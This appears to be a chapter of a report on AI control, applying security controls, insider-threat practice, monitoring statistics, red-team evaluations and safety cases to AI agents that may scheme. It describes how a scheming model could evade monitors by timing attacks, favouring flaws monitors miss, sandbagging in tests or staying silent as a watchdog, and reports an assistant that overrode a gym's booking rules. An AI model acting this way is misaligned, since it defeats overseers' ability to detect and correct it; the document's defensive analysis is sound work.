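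People are also part of the deployment, and an agent can influence them through its ordinary work, which it can't do to a hardware memory check. The reviewer in the coding example may read the agent's explanation of why a change is safe, and an administrator may receive a plausible request for wider permissions. Strictly enforcing the matrix won't help if the agent can persuade someone to change it.

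### Control and controls

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) keeps a large catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53. It includes least privilege (AC-06), event logging (AU-02) and penetration testing (CA-08), in which hired attackers try to break in. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains that organisations can select controls from the catalogue and adapt them to their own risks. An organisation can therefore have 200 controls, or have half of them in place, whereas control in the AI sense is a single condition that a deployment either meets or does not.

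NIST is now adapting the catalogue to AI in a project first called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems, or COSAiS. An overlay is a ready-made selection of controls with guidance on applying them. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes overlays as derived by tailoring a standard baseline. NIST does not require anyone to use the overlays, and organisations can adopt only some of the suggestions.

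According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, the project took the name COSIS on 20 October 2026. Under an executive order issued in September, federal agencies must write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". NIST proposes five use cases: generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents working together, and AI developers. On 20 October, the project page had an outline for predictive AI but no draft for single agents or groups of agents. In that outline, issued in January, NIST (2026) promised drafts of the first two volumes by the end of June. It planned to put a joint volume on single agents and groups of agents last in the series, and expected to finish all the volumes in 2027 if it had the resources.

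The overlays may help a company control its agents, but NIST says they focus mainly on protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and users. NIST chooses the controls by starting from a list of known attacks on AI systems. Its sample entry on least privilege begins with limiting use of the model to authorised people, although NIST also tells organisations to give models only the access rights they need.

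In their October guidance, NIST, NSA and CISA define a "control incident" as one in which an agent compromises the operator's policies, controls or security measures through significant actions that nobody instructed it to take. They explain that an AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a computer system or information is the target of a cybersecurity incident. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's computers on its own initiative. If an outsider hijacks the agent with planted instructions, its actions count as instructed under the definition, so the hijacking is not primarily a control incident. A control claim that allows for help from outsiders would still have to cover the hijacking.

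### Security principles for AI agents

In July 2026 the Singapore AI Safety Institute published its research priorities and a companion report on AI agents. The report sets out ten principles. The three it assigns to the design stage are least privilege, traceable identity and auditability, which come fairly directly from computer security. The other seven are validated deployment, adversarial resilience, multi-agent stability, runtime assurance (checking the agent's behaviour as it works), interruptibility, legibility and human oversight.

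The Singapore AI Safety Institute calls least privilege one of the clearest areas of emerging agreement, with similar advice from bodies in Singapore, China and the United States, though it isn't yet an enforceable rule. An administrator traditionally sets a program's permissions once, but the companion report recommends that an agent's permissions change with its task. The coding agent might have read-only permission while it looks for a bug, gain permission to write one proposal when it finds the bug, and lose that permission after submitting the fix. The companion report also cites work by the AI company Anthropic on isolating its coding agent. Anthropic argues that such an agent needs limits on both the files it can change and the networks it can reach, because it could use either kind of access to escape the limits on the other.

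Traceable identity means giving each agent an identifier that others can verify, along with credentials that expire, cover only certain actions and can't be passed on. The access matrix depends on this, because if the coding agent logs in under the reviewer's account, the permission checker will treat it as the reviewer and let it approve its own proposals. Security frameworks cited in the companion report recommend that an agent prove both who it is and whom it is acting for, instead of posing as its user. This gets difficult when agents create other agents that exist for only a few minutes, since permanent credentials are impractical for them.

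Auditability means that authorised people can reconstruct what an agent did and verify the record. The Singapore AI Safety Institute recommends logs that reveal tampering, and notes that the logs need protection because they may contain sensitive information. Saltzer and Schroeder were doubtful about relying on records instead of prevention, because a clever attacker could erase the evidence of tampering. The agent in the coding example should therefore have no permission to edit its own log. Even a perfect log helps most when the company can repair the damage. Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of a stolen battle plan, which becomes worthless if its owners discover the theft and make a new plan. A company whose logs show that somebody has copied its model's weights can't make the copy worthless.

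The companion report describes its findings as exploratory, and says that practices for managing agents are still at an early stage.

### Why a full checklist is not enough

A company could adopt all of these safeguards and still not have control. Suppose it gives its coding agent only the permissions in the matrix, assigns it a unique identity, records everything it does and requires two keys for every merge. If the merge program runs the agent's code with the program's own permissions, the agent can still write to the main branch without either key. Each safeguard works as described, but none of them covers this flaw, which is in how two parts of the system interact.

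Saltzer and Schroeder explain that such flaws are hard to rule out because preventing all unauthorised use is a "negative requirement". To prove that a system meets it, designers must show that they have anticipated every possible threat. Concentrating on a few strong mechanisms can create false confidence in the whole system. Anderson similarly criticises an earlier Defense Department task force report on computer security. Its criteria for secure systems were necessary but not sufficient, and he thought publishing them might have done harm.

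A deployment can also be controlled even if it lacks some of the measures on a security checklist. If the agent has no possible route to the model's weights, it can't reach them whether or not there is an audit log. The log may still be useful for other reasons, such as finding out who introduced a bug.

Checklists are still useful. The Singapore AI Safety Institute says that developers could have prevented many recent AI incidents with existing methods, and a checklist is an easy way to find out whether a developer has used them. To claim control, the company also has to trace the routes by which the agent could cause the harm in question and show what blocks each one. It then has to allow for routes it hasn't thought of, which is difficult because the agent may be better at finding them than the company is.

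## What the idea takes from insider-threat practice

An insider threat is a danger from someone inside an organisation's defences. Organisations had to guard against such threats long before they had AI agents. A bank clerk or a nuclear engineer, for example, needs access to do their job and may know of a weakness that the security staff have missed. The *GDM AI Control Roadmap* (2026), Google DeepMind's plan for the agents it uses internally, treats AI control as a form of insider-threat prevention.

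### Who counts as an insider

*Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines an insider as any person who has or had authorised access to, or knowledge of, an organisation's resources. *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021), often called the CERT guide, uses a similar definition and draws on more than 3,000 cases in which a court convicted the insider or found them liable. Both definitions cover accidents as well as malice, so an employee who mistypes an email address and sends a confidential document to a competitor is also an insider threat.

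For nuclear sites, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) publication *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats* (2020) defines an insider more narrowly, as someone with authorised access who could commit or assist a deliberate malicious act. It also describes an "unwitting insider", whom someone else exploits without their knowledge, for instance by getting them to click a malicious link. An AI agent that an outsider has hijacked with planted instructions is in much the same position.

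The IAEA lists three advantages that insiders can have over outsiders: access, authority and knowledge. One may be enough. A manager at headquarters who can't enter the nuclear site might still be able to send it a false delivery order. These advantages also give insiders more time than outsiders. They can choose the weakest target and the best moment, or steal material in amounts too small for the instruments to detect. They can also do one suspicious thing and wait to see whether anyone notices.

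The coding agent from the previous section has all of these advantages to some degree. It has access to the code, and working on it teaches the agent how the company tests changes. Its authority is limited, but people act on what it writes. Because it works on the code every day, it could hold back a harmful proposal until the most careful reviewer is on holiday.

### Whether officials count AI agents as insiders

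CISA's definition uses the word "person", as do most of the American rules on insiders. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, call this a coverage gap, because programmes written for people may not cover AI models. Their memo, from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, notes that the US military's AI platform has over 1.3 million users and that models now run on classified networks. They call the risk from such models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk posed by human staff. That reasonably describes the harm a model could do with its access, but it doesn't follow that the same precautions will work.

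CISA revised its guide to insider threats on 9 September 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide*, the new material on AI covers its use to manipulate or deceive. Rex Booth, head of security at the software company SailPoint, goes further in SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar*, arguing that insiders now include "machine accounts or AI agents". The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, also says that agents working inside an organisation could pose insider threats.

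*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with security agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, comes closest among official guidance to treating agents as insiders. The agencies warn that an attacker can exploit a compromised agent "as an insider threat", using its legitimate access to steal data or disable defences while it appears to work normally. The attacker in this scenario is an outsider. The agencies discuss agents that deceive people or pursue goals in unintended ways under separate headings, and don't call them insiders. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks and never to give them broad access.

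The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) returned to unintended behaviour in August, citing an incident reported by ABC News as an example of goal misalignment. According to the report, an AI assistant altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA likewise treats an agent as a possible source of harm, but its term for this is a "control incident".

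### Vetting and removing access

Employers vet applicants so that people who are likely to do harm never get access. The IAEA recommends checking applicants' identity, qualifications and trustworthiness, including whether they have debts, a drug dependency or a grudge. It also recommends repeating the trustworthiness check during employment, most often for people with powerful access, such as network administrators.

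There is some evidence of warning signs. *Insider Threat*, a training text from the US Defense Information Systems Agency, cites a report on known American spies, which found that 80% had shown behaviour of security concern and 25% had been through a life crisis. But how useful these signs are depends on how many loyal employees also have crises, and the text gives no figure for that.

A company has to vet an AI model by testing it before giving it access, because it can't check the model's debts or call its former colleagues. Pistillo and colleagues recommend adversarial tests in the setting where the model will work, to find out both what it could do with its access and what it tends to do. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents may behave differently during an evaluation. Employers have a similar problem with job interviews, but they can also ask people who knew the applicant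 before. It is easier to know when to vet a model again than an employee, who might develop a gambling problem years into the job. A model changes when its developer updates it, so the company can vet it again then, provided that the developer announces the updates.

When employees leave, the IAEA recommends cancelling their access and changing the passwords, encryption keys and codes they knew. To remove an AI agent, a company would withdraw the agent's credentials and stop all its running copies and any other agents it had started. In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised organisations to have ways to interrupt or halt agents. Pistillo and colleagues want government bodies to decide in advance which behaviours would disqualify a model.

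Halting an AI agent is in one way easier than dismissing an employee, because the agent can do nothing more unless it has left copies or instructions behind, while a former employee keeps everything they learned. But it may be much more disruptive, since a reason to distrust one copy of a model is usually a reason to distrust them all. If that model writes most of a company's software, the company would in effect be suspending most of its programmers on the same day, so managers will be tempted to explain the incident away.

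### Separation of duties and the two-person rule

Separation of duties applies the two-key principle to staff. The IAEA extends the separation to areas of the site, working hours and information. A would-be thief then has to either find an accomplice or do something outside their normal work, which colleagues may notice.

*Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security* (Pistillo, Faraone and Herman, 2026) gives an example for AI. An analyst with clearance for secret documents asks an AI assistant to summarise handwritten notes from a top-secret briefing. Some lines of the notes have no classification marking. If the assistant marks those lines as unclassified and includes them in the summary, it may give the analyst top-secret information. The proposed remedy is to stop the assistant from adding markings to the notes and from using unmarked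 lines in summaries. It can still suggest a marking for each line, but a human classifier decides.

The Australian Signals Directorate suggests a similar division between agents, with one reading information and another taking actions. It recommends that several agents approve decisions with moderate stakes, and that a human also approve those with high stakes. The people who design or run the system should decide which actions need a human's approval, because an agent that made this decision could exempt itself.

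The two-person rule requires two people to be present for the same work and to watch each other. The IAEA says that at a nuclear site, each must have a clear view of the other and of the nuclear material, and must know enough to recognise an unauthorised act. It warns that the rule stops working if the two become complacent, perhaps because they are old friends, and recommends changing the pairs.

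A human who reviews an agent's code satisfies the rule only if he understands the code. He may also become complacent after approving 500 good proposals in a row, much as he might after working beside a trusted colleague for years. The company could rotate its reviewers, as a nuclear site would. It could also use a second agent as the reviewer, but then it matters a great deal whether both agents run on the same model.

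### Logs and behavioural monitoring

Logs help investigators and may also deter people who know about them. The IAEA recommends recording failed attempts to gain access as well as successful ones, since an insider may test the defences first. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends requiring human approval before an agent can delete logs. It gives the example of an agent with broad permissions whose job is to install security updates. A malicious employee asks it to install a patch and also to "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent does both.

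Agents can produce far more records than employees, because they write out long chains of reasoning and use a lot of background material. The Australian Signals Directorate says much of this may be repetitive or irrelevant to oversight, which makes anything important harder to find.

Behavioural monitoring looks for departures from normal behaviour. Gardner and colleagues recommend establishing a baseline for both staff and computer networks. The IAEA adds that signals that seem trivial separately may reveal a malicious act when investigators combine them. It also suggests decoys, such as a false file of secrets that nobody has a legitimate reason to open. Human insiders are still difficult to catch because the threats are subtle and adaptive and there is little data to learn from, according to *Responsible Artificial Intelligence for Insider Threat Mitigation* (2026), a Pacific Northwest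 National Laboratory report on nuclear sites.

An organisation can monitor an agent in the same way, and can also compare the agent's stated intentions with its actions. But a baseline of normal behaviour is most useful for catching someone who was honest and then changed. If a model has been scheming since it was deployed, the baseline will treat a scheming model's behaviour as normal. Decoys don't have this weakness, although a capable model may recognise them.

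### How far an agent resembles an employee

Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, complain that AI specialists and personnel-security specialists have almost no contact with each other, even though some methods for managing human insiders would also work for AI. But some methods for managing insiders depend on facts about people.

One such fact is that employees differ from one another. The *GDM AI Control Roadmap* puts the share of human employees who are insider threats at less than 0.1%, but says that the share of a company's AI agents could be close to 100%. Suppose exactly 0.1% of employees are malicious, and a company pairs them at random under the two-person rule. The chance that both members of a pair are malicious is about one in a million. Now suppose the company pairs two copies of a model that it thinks has a 5% chance of scheming. If one copy is scheming, the other probably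 is too, so the chance that both are is close to 5%, or about 50,000 times as high. A second copy is therefore a much weaker safeguard than a second person, although the copies would still have to coordinate, and different instructions might make them behave differently.

The Australian Signals Directorate recommends having agents check each other's outputs. A model from another developer would be a better checker than a second copy of the same model, although developers may train their models on similar data with similar methods.

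Employees also have something to lose. The IAEA expects most non-violent insiders to give up if they are likely to be identified, and recommends both punishing violations and treating staff well. An AI agent earns no wages and can't go to prison. The *GDM AI Control Roadmap* concludes that developers need new defences wherever organisations have relied mainly on deterrence. For example, a small company might let every programmer delete the customer database because anyone who did it would be fired and sued. Those threats don't apply to an agent, so the company would have to withhold that permission from it.

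AI agents can also act faster than human insiders. Nuclear sites use locks and barriers partly to delay an insider until guards arrive. The IAEA acknowledges that delay may not work in computer systems, where an insider can use existing credentials. For those systems, it puts more weight on prevention, detection and response. An agent that takes one action per second will take 600 more actions while a reviewer spends ten minutes on the first alarm. The company can prevent this by making the agent wait for the reviewer's decision, but then the agent works no faster than the reviewer.

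In other ways an agent is easier to guard against than an employee. A company can put a model through the same temptation thousands of times, changing one detail at a time and erasing its memory after each attempt. An employee would soon realise what was going on. Researchers can also examine the calculations inside a model, and the Australian Signals Directorate recommends tools for doing so. Nobody can yet reliably read a model's aims this way, but employers have no equivalent way to examine an employee's thinking, and some countries restrict even background checks.

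A company can also record all of an agent's instructions and actions, as long as the recording covers the tools the agent uses, some of which may run outside the monitored system. It can limit what agents remember and whom they communicate with, whereas it can't stop two employees from meeting after work.

Employees and AI agents may also help each other, so a company can't treat the two threats separately. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) compares a safety case, written as a research exercise for a company called RobotCorp, with British government guidance on human insiders. The safety case covered sabotage by a scheming AI, but not the possibility that an AI might influence employees, make a malicious employee more skilled or help an outsider get into the company's systems.

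### Ten harmful actions in a million

Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, of which ten are harmful. A monitor flags 99% of the harmful actions and only 0.1% of the harmless ones. On an average day, the results look like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 9.9 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Harmless actions | 1,000 | 998,990 | 999,990 |

The monitor makes very few mistakes, yet about 99% of its alarms are false. Statisticians call this a base-rate problem, because it comes from how rare harmful actions are in the first place. If b is the fraction of actions that are harmful, t is the fraction of harmful actions that the monitor flags, and f is the fraction of harmless actions that it flags, then

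share of alarms that are real = bt / (bt + (1 − b)f)

With these figures the share is just under 1%.

Reviewers have to check roughly 1,010 alarms a day. At five minutes each, that takes 84 hours, or twelve people reviewing for seven hours each, including at weekends. They will see about a hundred false alarms for every real one, so they may start dismissing alarms too quickly. The monitor flags 99% of harmful actions, but if reviewers recognise only 80% of the real alarms, just 79% of harmful actions will be stopped. That is about eight a day, with two getting through.

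A monitor that caught every harmful action would barely help, because it would still raise 1,000 false alarms a day. Reducing false alarms helps much more. If the monitor flagged only 0.01% of harmless actions, it would raise 100 false alarms, and about 9% of all alarms would be real.

The company could also have a second monitor check everything the first one flags. If the second monitor is just as accurate and its mistakes are independent, it will forward 9.8 real alarms and one false alarm, which one person could review in an hour. If it is a copy of the first monitor and makes the same mistakes, it will forward all 1,000 false alarms.

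Or the company could reduce the number of actions that need monitoring. Suppose it limits the agents' permissions so that only 10,000 of the million daily actions could do serious harm, and all ten harmful actions are among them. If the monitor checks only those 10,000, it will raise about ten false alarms a day along with the ten real ones. Reviewers would then have time to spend an hour on each alarm, and the agents could wait for a decision before taking the flagged actions.

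All these figures are based on a steady ten harmful actions a day. A scheming model might do nothing harmful for six months, during which the original monitor would raise about 180,000 false alarms. The reviewers would then have to recognise the first real one. The 99% is also an average over different kinds of harmful action, and a scheming model would favour the kinds that the monitor tends to miss, such as subtle flaws in the code.

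## What a red-team test of control can show

The monitor in the last example caught 99% of harmful actions. A company could only get such a figure from a test, and the figure's usefulness would depend on who chose the harmful actions. If the testers collected typical mistakes by careless agents, the company would learn little about how well the monitor catches a scheming model. To find out how well the safeguards would work against an adversary, someone has to act as one in the test.

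The company can't find this out by watching ordinary use, because a year without incident is evidence only about the strategy its model has been following. Schell (1979), in *Computer Security*, gives an example of the same mistake from the Second World War. Germany's high command relied on the Enigma cipher machine throughout the war and considered it completely safe, although the British had learned to read its messages early on. Schell, a US Air Force officer, complained that people were likewise arguing that the Air Force's computers were secure because nobody had caught an enemy breaking in.

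### From war games to tiger teams

A red team is a group assigned to play the adversary to test a defence. WTOP (2026) reports that the US military helped popularise the idea during the Cold War, when it used "enemy" teams to challenge its strategies. The practice is older than the name, and the Defense Science Board's *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), written by advisers to the US Defense Department, includes examples from the 1920s, the 1930s and the Second World War.

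One of its examples of failure is the Japanese navy's rehearsal for the Battle of Midway in May 1942. The presiding officer, Rear Admiral Ugaki, overruled the umpires when their decisions went against the Japanese side. When somebody asked how the carrier force would respond if enemy carriers appeared on its flank, the answer was vague. Nobody prepared for that possibility, and it happened in the battle.

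The US Navy has done better with a programme that has looked for weaknesses in its missile submarines since the early 1970s. The Defense Science Board says the programme has lasted partly because its team has access to details of the submarines and is free to criticise. The team also reports to a senior official outside the submarine programme.

In computer security, red teams were once called tiger teams. Schell served on several that tested military computers. Each team had a legitimate user's access to a small part of the information and tried to reach the rest. In his experience, they always found serious weaknesses within hours or days. After the manufacturer Honeywell fixed all the flaws that one team had reported, the team broke in again through a flaw that the fixes had introduced.

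Red teams can also start as outsiders. The National Academies' *Realizing the Potential of C4I* (1999) describes an exercise against US defence networks in which the red team received no insider information and used only openly available techniques. That was a sensible test of defences against outsiders, but Schell's arrangement suits a test of control better, because an AI agent already has legitimate access.

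### How a control evaluation works

A control evaluation tests whether a deployment's safeguards would prevent harm if the model were scheming. CeSIA describes it as a competitive game. The defenders, called the blue team, choose the safeguards. The red team then works out how a scheming model might get around them and builds a stand-in for that model, often by instructing or training a model to attack. Testers can observe whether the stand-in gets past the safeguards, which they use as a substitute because they can't directly observe what a model would do if it were scheming.

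The blue team has to finalize its safeguards before the red team plans its attack. Otherwise the blue team could adjust them to stop the particular attack it expects, which it couldn't do with a real scheming model. If the blue team improves the safeguards after a failure, the red team has to start again, since the improvements may have flaws.

Testers can't let the stand-in cause real harm, so they also need a substitute for the harm. Clymer and colleagues call these substitutes proxy tasks, and say that a red team should design them so that a model that fails at them could not carry out the real strategy either. A company that wants to protect its model's weights might put a dummy file in a sealed copy of its systems and count the safeguards as having failed if the file gets out. The copy also has to stay sealed, and in 2026 some tests of AI agents reached real systems.

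The testers score useful work as well as harm, because a company could prevent all harm by switching the model off. Suppose the company compares three sets of safeguards. It tests each against 300 attacks by the stand-in and gives the ordinary model 300 ordinary tasks.

| Safeguards | Attacks that succeed | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 240 | 270 |
| Moderate | 12 | 255 |
| Strict | 0 | 150 |

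The moderate safeguards stop most of the attacks, and the company loses only 15 tasks. That may be a good trade-off if the harm is a bug that someone can fix later, but if the harm is the loss of the model's weights, a 4% attack success rate is probably far too high. The company would then have to accept the strict safeguards and lose nearly half the work, find better safeguards, or not use the model for this job.

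### No failures in 300 trials

No attack got past the strict safeguards, but that doesn't mean the chance of failure is zero. Suppose for now that all 300 trials used the same strategy, that each had the same chance p of succeeding, and that they were independent. Then

chance of no failures in n trials = (1 − p)ⁿ

where a failure means that the safeguards fail. If p were 1%, the chance of getting through 300 trials without a failure would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. If p were higher, the chance would be lower still. Statisticians therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. A handy approximation, the rule of three, puts this upper limit at 3/n.

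The 95% means that safeguards with a failure rate of 1% or more would pass the test less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the failure rate is below 1%.

Lowering the upper limit from 1% to 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without a failure instead of 300. If the safeguards failed once in 300 trials, the upper limit would rise to about 1.6%.

The meaning of a test result also depends on what counts as one trial. The formula for control uses the chance of harm over a whole period, such as a month. If each trial is a single attempt, and the model gets 100 independent opportunities in a month, a 1% failure rate per attempt means a 63% chance of harm that month. To support a claim that the risk is within a monthly limit, the company must either simulate whole months or account for the number of opportunities.

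### When the adversary chooses

The calculation is valid for a single strategy because the model doesn't control what varies from trial to trial, such as what a reviewer chooses to read. It is invalid if the company treats 300 assorted attacks as a sample of everything a scheming model might do.

Suppose there are 1,000 attack methods, and the safeguards always stop 999 of them and never stop the other one. If testers pick a method at random for each trial, they have a 74% chance of completing 300 trials without seeing the safeguards fail. They could then correctly report that the failure rate for randomly chosen methods is below 1%, but a scheming model that found the one method that works would succeed every time.

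Choosing the moment has the same effect. Suppose the safeguards work perfectly except for one hour a week. Three hundred trials at random times have about a 17% chance of missing that hour. A model that knew about the hour could behave well for the other 167 hours and misbehave during that one.

In both examples the testers measured an average, but control depends on the worst case. Schell made this criticism of officials who summed up the threat to a computer as a single probability. He said that using such a figure can mean treating a planned attack as a random incident.

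Repeating the same few ideas doesn't help much either. If a red team tries ten methods 30 times each, it has 300 trials but has tested only ten methods. If those ten were a random sample and none worked, the company could say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 26% of methods work.

A red team is useful because it studies the safeguards, guesses where they are weakest and attacks there, rather than choosing attacks at random. Once it has found its best strategy, repeated trials can measure how often that strategy works. A report of 300 attacks and no successes is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the red team chose the attacks.

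Schell had little faith in this kind of evidence. He pointed out that testing every possible program on a large computer would take until after the sun burned out, and that new teams kept finding holes that earlier ones had missed. He thought the Air Force was lucky that its computers were so easy to break into, because the greater danger would come when a team failed and people could plausibly argue that the computer was secure.

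He preferred a security kernel, a small access checker much like Anderson's reference monitor. Designers could prove mathematically that it would prevent unauthorised access whatever other programs did, even if they used attacks the designers had never thought of. A company has no such proof for a language model that acts as a monitor, or for a human reviewer who may be tired, so it has to test them.

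### Turning the results into a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Carmakers, hospitals and others have since adopted them. A safety case sets out the steps from "our red team failed" to "this deployment is safe", so that other people can check them.

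The RobotCorp exercise in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* begins with the claim that a coding agent, including any updates to it, has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. The safety case then sets out narrower claims that support this one, the arguments connecting them, and the evidence. It also lists what each step depends on and "defeaters", which are things that could undo a claim. It argues only that RobotCorp could make a case that the agent is safe once it had put the safeguards in place and gathered the evidence.

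RobotCorp would have to support its claim partly by argument, because counting trials would not be enough. By the rule of three, it would need about 30,000 trials without a failure. If each trial simulated three months of work, the trials would total 7,500 years of simulated work and still cover only the strategies the red team had tried.

For the company with the strict safeguards, the argument might look like this:

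| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The red team found the best strategies open to the model | Records of its search | The red team is at least as able as the model |
| Those strategies almost never work | 300 trials of each without a failure | The test system is enough like the real one |
| The stand-in attacked as well as the model could | Its results after training | Training brought out the model's full ability |
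| The results will hold for the whole month | A list of changes that require a new test | The company will notice such changes |

Tests often don't closely resemble real deployments. Uuk and colleagues assessed 19 studies of abilities and tendencies that could lead to loss of control, and they couldn't confidently extend the findings of any of them to real deployments. They suspect that researchers may never be able to responsibly run a fully realistic test for the most dangerous properties. A company testing control can make the test more realistic by copying its own systems, though the copy won't include every employee an agent might talk to.

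Results also go out of date. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026), which tests the rules that govern groups of AI agents, recommends repeating the tests after any change to the model, its instructions, its resources or the rules. Another organisation can reuse the procedure but not the results. RobotCorp's claim covers future updates to its agent, so a test of today's version can't support all of it.

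Feakins and colleagues object more broadly that AI safety cases rely too heavily on developers having found nothing wrong just before deployment. An aeroplane is safe to fly because engineers reduced its risks throughout its design, and test flights are only part of the evidence. A red-team result on its own is open to this objection. The company would have a stronger case if it could also show that it had removed routes to harm while designing the deployment, so that the red team had less to search. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists other kinds of evidence that a developer could add, including logs from real operation and explanations of how a model produces its behaviour.

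Feakins and colleagues also report a criticism by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research. He thinks developers should focus on collecting evidence and that writing safety cases can make their reasoning worse. Someone whose job is to argue that a system is safe may well stop looking for reasons it isn't.

### Whether the red team is good enough

The weakest assumption in the table is that the red team is at least as capable as the model, because a company has no complete list of good strategies to compare with the ones its red team found. For the other assumptions, it can compare the test system with the real one, train the stand-in for longer to see whether it improves, and log every change.

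Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption could be hard to justify, but list some advantages red teams have over models. A red team knows what the safeguards are, can refine its attacks over many attempts, and can use AI systems to help. Shah and colleagues, discussing human attackers, recommend giving the red team extra advantages because a real attacker might put in much more effort. They also recommend keeping the red team separate from the people who build the safeguards, so that the two groups are less likely to share blind spots.

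Such advantages can make a clean result more convincing. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes the option of giving the red team the correct answers to the questions it asks a model. Its members can then spot and fix the model's mistakes more easily than a real attacker could. But a red team with too much help may defeat safeguards that would have been good enough in practice.

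Organisations can also weaken their own red teams. The Defense Science Board warns that a red team may give its sponsor the answer the sponsor wants, or may imagine an adversary who thinks as it does. The board also criticises Millennium Challenge 2002, a US military experiment that was supposed to give the opposing force some freedom of action. It says the organisers orchestrated events so much that the exercise became more of a demonstration than an experiment. An AI company with a launch date to meet could be tempted to orchestrate its own red-team test in the same way.

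The company could check its red team by hiring a second one. Suppose the first team finds 20 flaws and the second, working separately, finds 15, of which five are on both lists. The first team has found a third of the second team's flaws. If it has also found a third of all flaws, there are about 60, and about 30 that neither team has found. Biologists use this method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. But the estimate assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find. If two human teams produced identical lists, the method would suggest that no flaws were left, even if a model could find some that no human would notice.

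That becomes a bigger worry as models improve. Clymer and colleagues think red teams can probably compete with moderately capable models, but that a model that does superhuman work might also make superhuman plans for evading safeguards. They add that such a model might not be able to devote enough of its computing power to planning an escape, but they aren't sure how strong this argument is. Help from AI systems is also limited, because the most capable assistant available to the red team may be the model it is testing. If that model were scheming, it would have a reason to withhold its best ideas.

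A red-team test is much better at disproving a claim of control than at proving one. A single strategy that works reliably in a fair test shows that the deployment isn't controlled. If every attack fails, the company has learned only that its safeguards can withstand this red team.

### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise a test, is a serious problem for tests of alignment because a scheming model could behave well whenever it recognised one. In a control evaluation, the red team usually tells the stand-in to attack, so it doesn't matter if the stand-in knows it is in a test. *Why it's hard to make settings for high stakes control* explains that the purpose is to measure what the model can do, not what it is inclined to do.

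Models are now fairly good at recognising tests. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models a mixture of records from tests and real use, and asked which were which. They scored each model by how often it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than the same company's older ones. *EvalDetectBench* measures how well models recognise tests when asked, so it may overstate how often they notice one unprompted. It also relies on them to answer honestly.

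*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the calculations inside six models rather than questioning the models. All six processed test prompts and ordinary prompts differently enough for a simple statistical method to tell the prompts apart.

A model that recognises a test won't necessarily behave differently. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which saying they were in a test had little effect on how models behaved. It also cites evidence that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. Even so, one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test, and the Singapore AI Safety Institute's research priorities include tests that still work when the model recognises them.

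Evaluation awareness can undermine a control evaluation if the stand-in knows it is being tested and holds back. Suppose the company uses the untrusted model itself as the stand-in and tells it to attack. If the model is scheming, it has a reason to attack badly, so that the company will trust weak safeguards. The company might then see 300 attacks fail without learning what the model could do. Clymer and colleagues recommend training the model to succeed at the proxy tasks, for example on human demonstrations, and showing that this training reliably brings out its abilities. The red team can also devise the strategies itself, so that it doesn't depend on the model's ideas.

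The problem also returns wherever the company relies on an AI system's good behaviour, as it does with a watchdog model. To trust the watchdog to report what it finds, the company must test its alignment, and the watchdog may recognise the test. Training the coding agent to attack harder won't reveal whether the watchdog would stay silent outside the test.

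## The argument for containing a model whose aims cannot be verified

A company that distrusts a model could leave it switched off, which is safer than any set of safeguards. The argument for using the model under control instead has four premises:

1. Developers can't yet verify the aims of a capable model.
2. Up to some level of capability, safeguards can prevent unacceptable harm even if the model is hostile.
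3. A model restricted in this way can still do valuable work.
4. That work, or the time gained, helps to make later and more capable systems safe.

The argument for containment depends on three assumptions. The first is that developers can't verify a model's aims. If they could, they could refuse to use any model whose aims were bad. The second is that safeguards can hold without making the model useless. If they can't, the company should leave it off. The third is that the model's work will help make later systems safer. If it doesn't, control only postpones the danger.

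Critics and defenders of control mostly disagree about whether work by restricted models will help with later systems and how long safeguards will hold. Critics rarely claim that developers can already verify a model's aims, and defenders accept that safeguards will fail against a capable enough model.

### What a model learns from being graded

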